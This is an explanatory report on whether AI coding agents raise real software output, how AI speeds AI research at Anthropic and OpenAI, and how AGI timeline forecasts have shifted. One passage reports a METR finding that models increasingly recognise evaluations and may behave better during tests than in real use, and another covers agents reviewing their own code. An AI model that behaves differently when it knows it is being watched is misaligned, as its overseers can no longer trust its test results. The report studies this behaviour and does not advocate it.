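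Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firms are growing.

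Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. A team resolves an issue once the code is in use. After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more code, but the number of resolved issues did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The issues had not become larger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take.

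The extra code was waiting for review or going back for changes. According to the Ars Technica article, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), the share of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. About 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of review comments.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14, with data up to August 2026. The figures for the new version come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) gives the same numbers of firms and developers.

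| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Time in review | +49% (until merged) | +56% (until approved) |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline |

The revision weakens the headline claim that agents do not produce more software. If the 14% figure is right, finished tasks increased about two fifths as much as pull requests did. The newer data include later agents, which may partly explain the change, but the set of firms also changed.

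Woodruff, a software developer, had argued days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without reading it. He changed his mind because the revised paper found that firms moved people from coding to reviewing, and that developers received no more bug reports than before. He now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load, though he notes that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

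Firms cannot quickly remove the review bottleneck by hiring, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, if review keeps its current pace, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341%. These are model results, not forecasts, but they show how much growth in output depends on whether agents can take over review.

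*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, reports a larger gap between code and releases. Once developers had used all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they saved 180% more changes to their code. The gains were smaller at each stage closer to the user, with the number of projects rising by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

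### Letting agents do the reviewing

One reply to these studies is that agents can also do the later stages. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. A person who reads hundreds of plausible lines from an agent tends to approve them because they look right and the tests pass, so the review gives little assurance. The review queue also grows in proportion to how fast agents write. Monperrus would have an independent agent review most changes and people review only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must be accountable.

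The paper presents no new data, but one company has gone much of the way toward this arrangement. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

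The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI took over much of that work.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

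After merging AI-written code, developers did not have to undo more of their changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also don't show whether customers benefited from the extra changes.

The company was unusually favorable for agents, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code started since 2022. In older code the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for an overall increase of between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. They give a range because they cannot tell how much of the rise that occurred across all developers at the same time was due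 to AI.

Another company has had less success. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, analyzed 2,590 survey responses from a large multinational software company. Developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. They found AI review more useful when the company gave people time for review, when developers took more responsibility for checking their own changes, and when reviewers focused on the most important concerns.

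An AI reviewer also adds little if it misses the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus proposes using several agents based on different models. However, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of engineers and managers said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. Only 14% had clear standards that they applied consistently to AI-written code. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review.

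Agents' code may need less scrutiny than many people assume. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from human developers in popular open-source projects. The agents' changes showed signs of security problems no more often than the human changes and needed no more follow-up work per line. But people may have given the agents narrow, well-described tasks, so the result does not show that agents would do as well on all of a developer's work.

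MIT Sloan reports that the GitHub study's researchers expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks. This seems likely for routine changes with good tests. The booking example is harder, because an AI reviewer would need to know that the billing program had been making up for the error, which may not be written down anywhere.

### Whole projects that clients paid for

Most benchmarks test one stage of a job. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests whether an agent can deliver a whole job. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours.

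An agent receives a client's brief and files. People then compare its work with a freelancer's work on the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Such work is judged differently from a typical benchmark task. A coding benchmark checks whether certain tests pass. A client who ordered an animated advertisement will reject it if the product changes shape between scenes, even if the script, music and length are all correct. The client also needs a usable file, so the agent has to handle design software and judge images and sound as well as text. If a project has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten on only about 11% of projects.

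The 2.5% is a baseline from autumn 2025, when agents that already impressed programmers could complete almost none of the paid projects in a broader range of fields. Agents have since become much better at operating software and at long tasks, so the figure does not measure what they can do in December 2026.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Princeton's study of reliability, expect similar delays throughout the economy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread as electricity and other powerful technologies did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations then adopt them and reorganize their work around them. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention does not automatically speed up adoption. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained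 much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Narayanan (2026) defended this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July. He said that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that "normal" does not mean mundane. He made an exception for a future break in the pattern, such as AI that improves itself, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and advised his audience to build skills that complement AI.

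Surveys of businesses are mostly consistent with this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses US Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026, when 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that most companies mainly bought subscriptions. The researchers suspect that productivity gains have not yet appeared in revenue, as happened with earlier technologies.

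The company that doubled its pull requests also took time to adapt. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. He and colleagues compare this delay to what happened with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies reorganized their work and taught their staff new skills.

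The main objection is that adoption has been fast by historical standards. In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA team, reported by Scientific American, 90% said they used AI at work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests the company attributed to AI rose from almost none to about 90% in roughly a year. The tools ran on computers the developers already had, so nobody had to rebuild a factory, and an update could improve every copy at once.

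Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. An individual can start using an agent in an afternoon, but a company takes longer to decide which changes can go out without human review, who is responsible when one fails, and what its former reviewers should do instead. Software companies are making those decisions first. If most of them make them within a year or two, the comparison with electricity will seem to overstate how long adoption takes, at least for work that people do on computers.

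### What slow effects say about AGI

Slow economic effects do not prove that progress toward AGI is slow. If a company hired 100 excellent engineers at once, they would soon write more code than the existing staff could review, and they would not yet know the program well enough to review one another's work. The resulting backlog would not mean that the new engineers lacked general intelligence.

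After six months, though, the new engineers could do much of the reviewing themselves, while agents that do not learn on the job would still depend on notes and on colleagues who know the program. If companies try hard for years to remove the review bottleneck and it persists, that would be evidence that agents lack something people have. If it disappears as companies give agents better records and more authority, the cause was mostly organizational.

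The cause of a delay therefore matters more than its length. If a firm takes six months to give a coding agent legal approval, the delay is not evidence of what the agent can do. But when reviewers ask for changes in nearly twice as many pull requests, that suggests a problem with the work itself and supports Witkin's argument that unreliable output will limit how many jobs AI replaces.

The relevance of results from real jobs also depends on how AGI is defined. A system could meet a cognitive definition before any company had used it. OpenAI's definition is economic, so these results count directly, but only where employers have given agents a fair trial. By early 2026, most American firms had not used AI in any part of their business.

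## Agents that speed up AI research

The companies that build agents use them heavily, including to build better AI. If agents make this research faster, work that would take human engineers a decade might take much less time. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence.

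### The feedback loop

An AI researcher has an idea for improving a model, writes code to test it, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. Agents can write the code, run the experiment and suggest ideas. When an idea works, developers build it into the next model, which makes a better agent for the next round of research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding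 agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

Agents can speed up research without being reliable. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's ideas improves a model, and a program can measure the improvement. If the agent tries 100 independent ideas, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one works, and the researchers can discard the ones that don't. Research could therefore accelerate well before agents are dependable enough to replace employees.

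In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model provides more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gains from each round outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop and each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten generations would take about 27 months instead of 60, and the tenth would take less than one month. But if the problems become harder as fast as the agents improve, every generation would still take six months. Agents can therefore be very useful to researchers without causing runaway progress.

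### Computing power for experiments

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms and training methods use that power. Agents can improve the algorithms and methods, but they do not add computing power.

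If better methods and more computing power each account for half of normal progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If methods account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which gives

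rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers need four times as much labor to double the rate of progress and nine times as much to triple it. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more labor to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now need a tenfold uplift. This means that everything a researcher does, including thinking and reading, would take a tenth of the time, which is a larger gain than ten assistants would provide.

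In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Cotra notes that this closely matches the tenfold estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In METR's May survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and a summary that counted a missing answer as a negative one.

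Cotra's formula also shows why limited computing power may eventually hold researchers back. If computing power stays the same, each further doubling of the pace of research takes four times as much labor. The limit is stricter if researchers must wait for each result before planning the next experiment. If an experiment takes two days to set up and two days to run, instant setup only doubles the pace.

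Davidson thinks the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent progress from accelerating. He still considers a later limit plausible, because some algorithms may become useful only in larger models. Researchers would then need ever more computing power to benefit from them.

### Judgment about what to try

Good judgment reduces the need for computing power, because a researcher who can pick the best ten ideas out of 1,000 has to run only ten experiments. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that agents are much better at improving a measurable result than at deciding which research is worth doing.

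In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small, openly available models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Agents are well suited to measurable failures because they can check whether a method helped and then try again.

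*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, instead tested judgment by having models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

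The test covers only safety research, and agreeing with experts is not the same as predicting which project will succeed. The estimate of 77% also implies that people often disagree with the labels. But if models judge as poorly as these results suggest, they will have to make up for it by running more experiments, which takes computing power that labs are short of.

METR found a similar division of labor at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers reported "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

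### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its released models.

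The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the results that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
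| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress in one. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

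Including unreleased models in the data made a lasting acceleration look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 times to METR's 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it.

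METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

After considering all the evidence, including what it could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with the main conclusion.

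Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its overall conclusions, but not important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the company under review still decided which evidence the public could see.

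METR also disclosed two problems with the process. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, and a member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated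 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

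In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74). The other factors would then account for a speed-up of about 1.15 times, because the two speed-ups multiply to give the doubling.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than coding agents. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores changed similarly in late 2025, and the company may have adopted the same kind of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated,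 apparently because of reasoning models.

This explanation fits the public scores well. It could also explain why Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, some of which had already sped up. METR's judgment deserves some weight because it had access to evidence about the cause that it could not publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence rules out nostalgebraist's account.

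Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the change to computing power for experiments, which is different from the compute used to train finished models. His calculation uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power for experiments⁰·⁴⁵

Under this formula, Anthropic would need 3.5 times as much labor to double its software progress if its computing power for experiments stayed the same. If that computing power doubled too, twice as much labor would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Accounting for this added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

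Agents could still be what made the extra computing power worth using. But if Tadepalli is right, the loop depends on chips as well as better software, and Anthropic could not keep accelerating at the same rate without more chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this prediction, and that other methods mainly make use of it.

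The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of *L* means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of e⁻ᴸ. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

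| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR of 13 models' loss on the same set of code from OpenAI's own programs, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

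Pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

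Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress the measure misses in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast over time as those of the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies like OpenAI.

Toby Ord has suggested that the sharp bend in OpenAI's record may also be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss, and it acknowledges that the test set is small. But that change alone cannot easily explain a bend in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact.

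If the acceleration is real, it is evidence against the idea that each company gets only one jump from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had its jump in 2024 and then began improving faster at a different stage of training. The record does not show whether agents caused the acceleration, since larger models, better data or ideas from human researchers could also have lowered the loss. Pachocki wrote that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027.

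### What faster research would mean for jobs

In his keynote arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, Narayanan said people should take self-improving AI seriously, but he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". On his account of how technologies spread, automated research would speed up the invention of better models, but not the slower work of turning them into products and adopting them. On the day of its release, even a much better model would not have a hospital's records or the authority to change how the hospital treats patients.

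Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI to keep improving itself once it can replace a company's human researchers. They think it might soon outperform the best human experts at virtually every task. Such AI could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting systems, rewriting procedures and checking results. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

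Narayanan allows that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern, so the two views differ mainly on whether the self-improvement loop will become strong enough to do so. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but he still considers an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, "far from inevitable".

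Even a strong loop would shorten some delays more than others. An agent could rewrite a hospital's software overnight, but the hospital might still wait months for a regulator's approval, and patients or staff might refuse to use the new software.

### Whether reliability would follow

Faster research might also make agents more dependable. Under the constant-failure-rate model, cutting failures to a tenth takes about 23 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months. If research went twice as fast, it would take about 12 months. But this assumes that faster research improves reliability as much as capability, and METR's estimate is about capability on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

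In a March 2026 note, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. If agents do research to raise a score like this, they may produce models that pass more tests without producing many more changes that a maintainer would accept.

Agents that do AI research could help a great deal with the parts of reliability that are easy to measure. A program can repeat a task 100 times, reword the instructions or make a tool fail, and score the results. Agents could use those scores to develop better training methods, as the automated researchers at Anthropic did with deception and sycophancy. That study is the best evidence that agents can make AI more dependable as well as more capable, although it used small models and failures that people had already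 identified.

Test scores may become a worse guide to how models behave in actual use as models improve. In another METR note, from November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in actual use, so agents doing research to raise the score might improve only behavior during tests.

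Other failures take time to appear. An agent that handles a company's payments might make a mistake that nobody notices until the annual audit. Agents can simulate thousands of audits in a day, but each simulation includes only the kinds of mistakes that a person or model built into it.

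## What forecasters expected and what happened

Both the short route and the long one imply dates for artificial general intelligence, and by December 2026 enough forecasts had come due to check them against events. Most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and how much revenue it would generate. Few of their predictions were about whether people could depend on agents. Forecasts of when AI will take over coding or AI research also rest on assumptions that nobody can measure well.

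### Trend, threshold and growth curve

A forecaster can estimate when AI will automate coding by extending a trend, such as METR's time horizon, until it reaches a level that would amount to full automation. The forecaster chooses that level and assumes a growth curve for the trend.

For example, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. Suppose an agent could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reached one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. That is 9.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, such an agent would arrive in mid-2029. The table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes.

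| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| One-year threshold, four months per doubling | Mid-2029 |
| One-month threshold | Early 2028 |
| Three-year threshold | Late 2029 |
| Seven months per doubling | Late 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Mid-2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | Early 2031 |

Forecasters call growth superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A good argument that the time horizon must eventually grow this way is that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. But forecasters can't infer from this argument when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

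### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's trend to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI capable enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then moves the date later to account for slower growth in computing power and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research. Because most of its parameters are uncertain, the model runs many simulations with different values and reports the range of dates.

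For the period after the Automated Coder, the model estimates how quickly AI will acquire research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The last stage leads to superintelligence by way of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the milestone closest to AGI in the cognitive sense, and the project uses it as its definition of AGI when comparing old and new AGI forecasts.

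The forecast date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on a setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this setting alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reported a smaller but still large effect in December 2025. Assuming steady exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast date by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

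More data may not determine this setting, because very long time horizons have no clear meaning. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with a manager's feedback, or could do the whole project alone. METR's tasks include no extended interaction with a person, so they cannot answer this question. The threshold is uncertain for the same reason. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

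### METR's simpler model

Kwa built a model with eight settings instead of 33 and no time horizon at all. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the share of AI research that AI can automate, *f*, depends on the computing power available, *C*, and how efficiently software uses it, *S*:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

Here *E* is the level of *C* × *S* at which AI automates half the work, and *v* sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. People do only the remaining share, 1 − *f*, which multiplies their effective labor by 1/(1 − *f*). The multiplier is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. More labor speeds up software progress, but with diminishing returns. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, a hundredfold increase in labor makes progress less than three times as fast.

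A rough calculation shows why Kwa's forecast for 99% automation falls in the early 2030s. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so their product was growing 13-fold. With the middle value for *v*, going from 50% to 99% automation requires that product to grow about 500,000-fold, which takes five years at this pace. The extreme values of *v* give a range from just under three years to seven and a half years. In the full model, growth in computing power slows after 2029 and new improvements get harder to find, but automation speeds up research. That model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

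Kwa made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates the last fraction of the work and that research taste does not improve separately from other skills. Even so, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The model avoids the problem of interpreting long horizons, but its inputs are educated guesses, and the project took about 15 hours. It is also hard to test against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

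### From AI 2027 to the longer forecast

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times, and they have not all been for the same milestone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, though many readers took it as the central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and his coauthor Eli Lifland's was 2031.

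The most likely year for AGI to arrive can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 5% in 2030 and a smaller chance in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived does not reach 50% until the end of 2030.

A critic who writes as titotal prompted the first large revision by identifying several errors in the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the main correction would have delayed the median for a Superhuman Coder by about nine months. The Superhuman Coder was the original model's main milestone and is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder.

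With Lifland's median settings, the new model of December 2025 pushed the forecast for the Superhuman Coder back further, from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimated effect of partial automation on research. The old model had overestimated this effect, partly because of a bug and partly because it left out the fact that software research gets harder as it advances. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend accounted for most of the rest. The project said its views had changed more because of these changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

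Several newspapers then exaggerated the change. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the new model's output under Lifland's settings, and attributed the result to Kokotajlo. His own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Before that, it had moved much further in the other direction, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022.

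### The revisions of 2026

During 2026 the forecasts became shorter again. The table gives the medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of the April change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's results for newer models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold accounts for about six months of the change. That threshold is a judgment about what the trend means, and it cannot be checked against METR's data.

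In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on the time horizon and preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of two, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

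This calculation depends less on the threshold. Raising it from 20 to the full model's 32 adds only about four months. The current uplift is harder to establish. If it were 1.2, at the upper end of what METR found in its developer trial, the calculation would give mid-2029.

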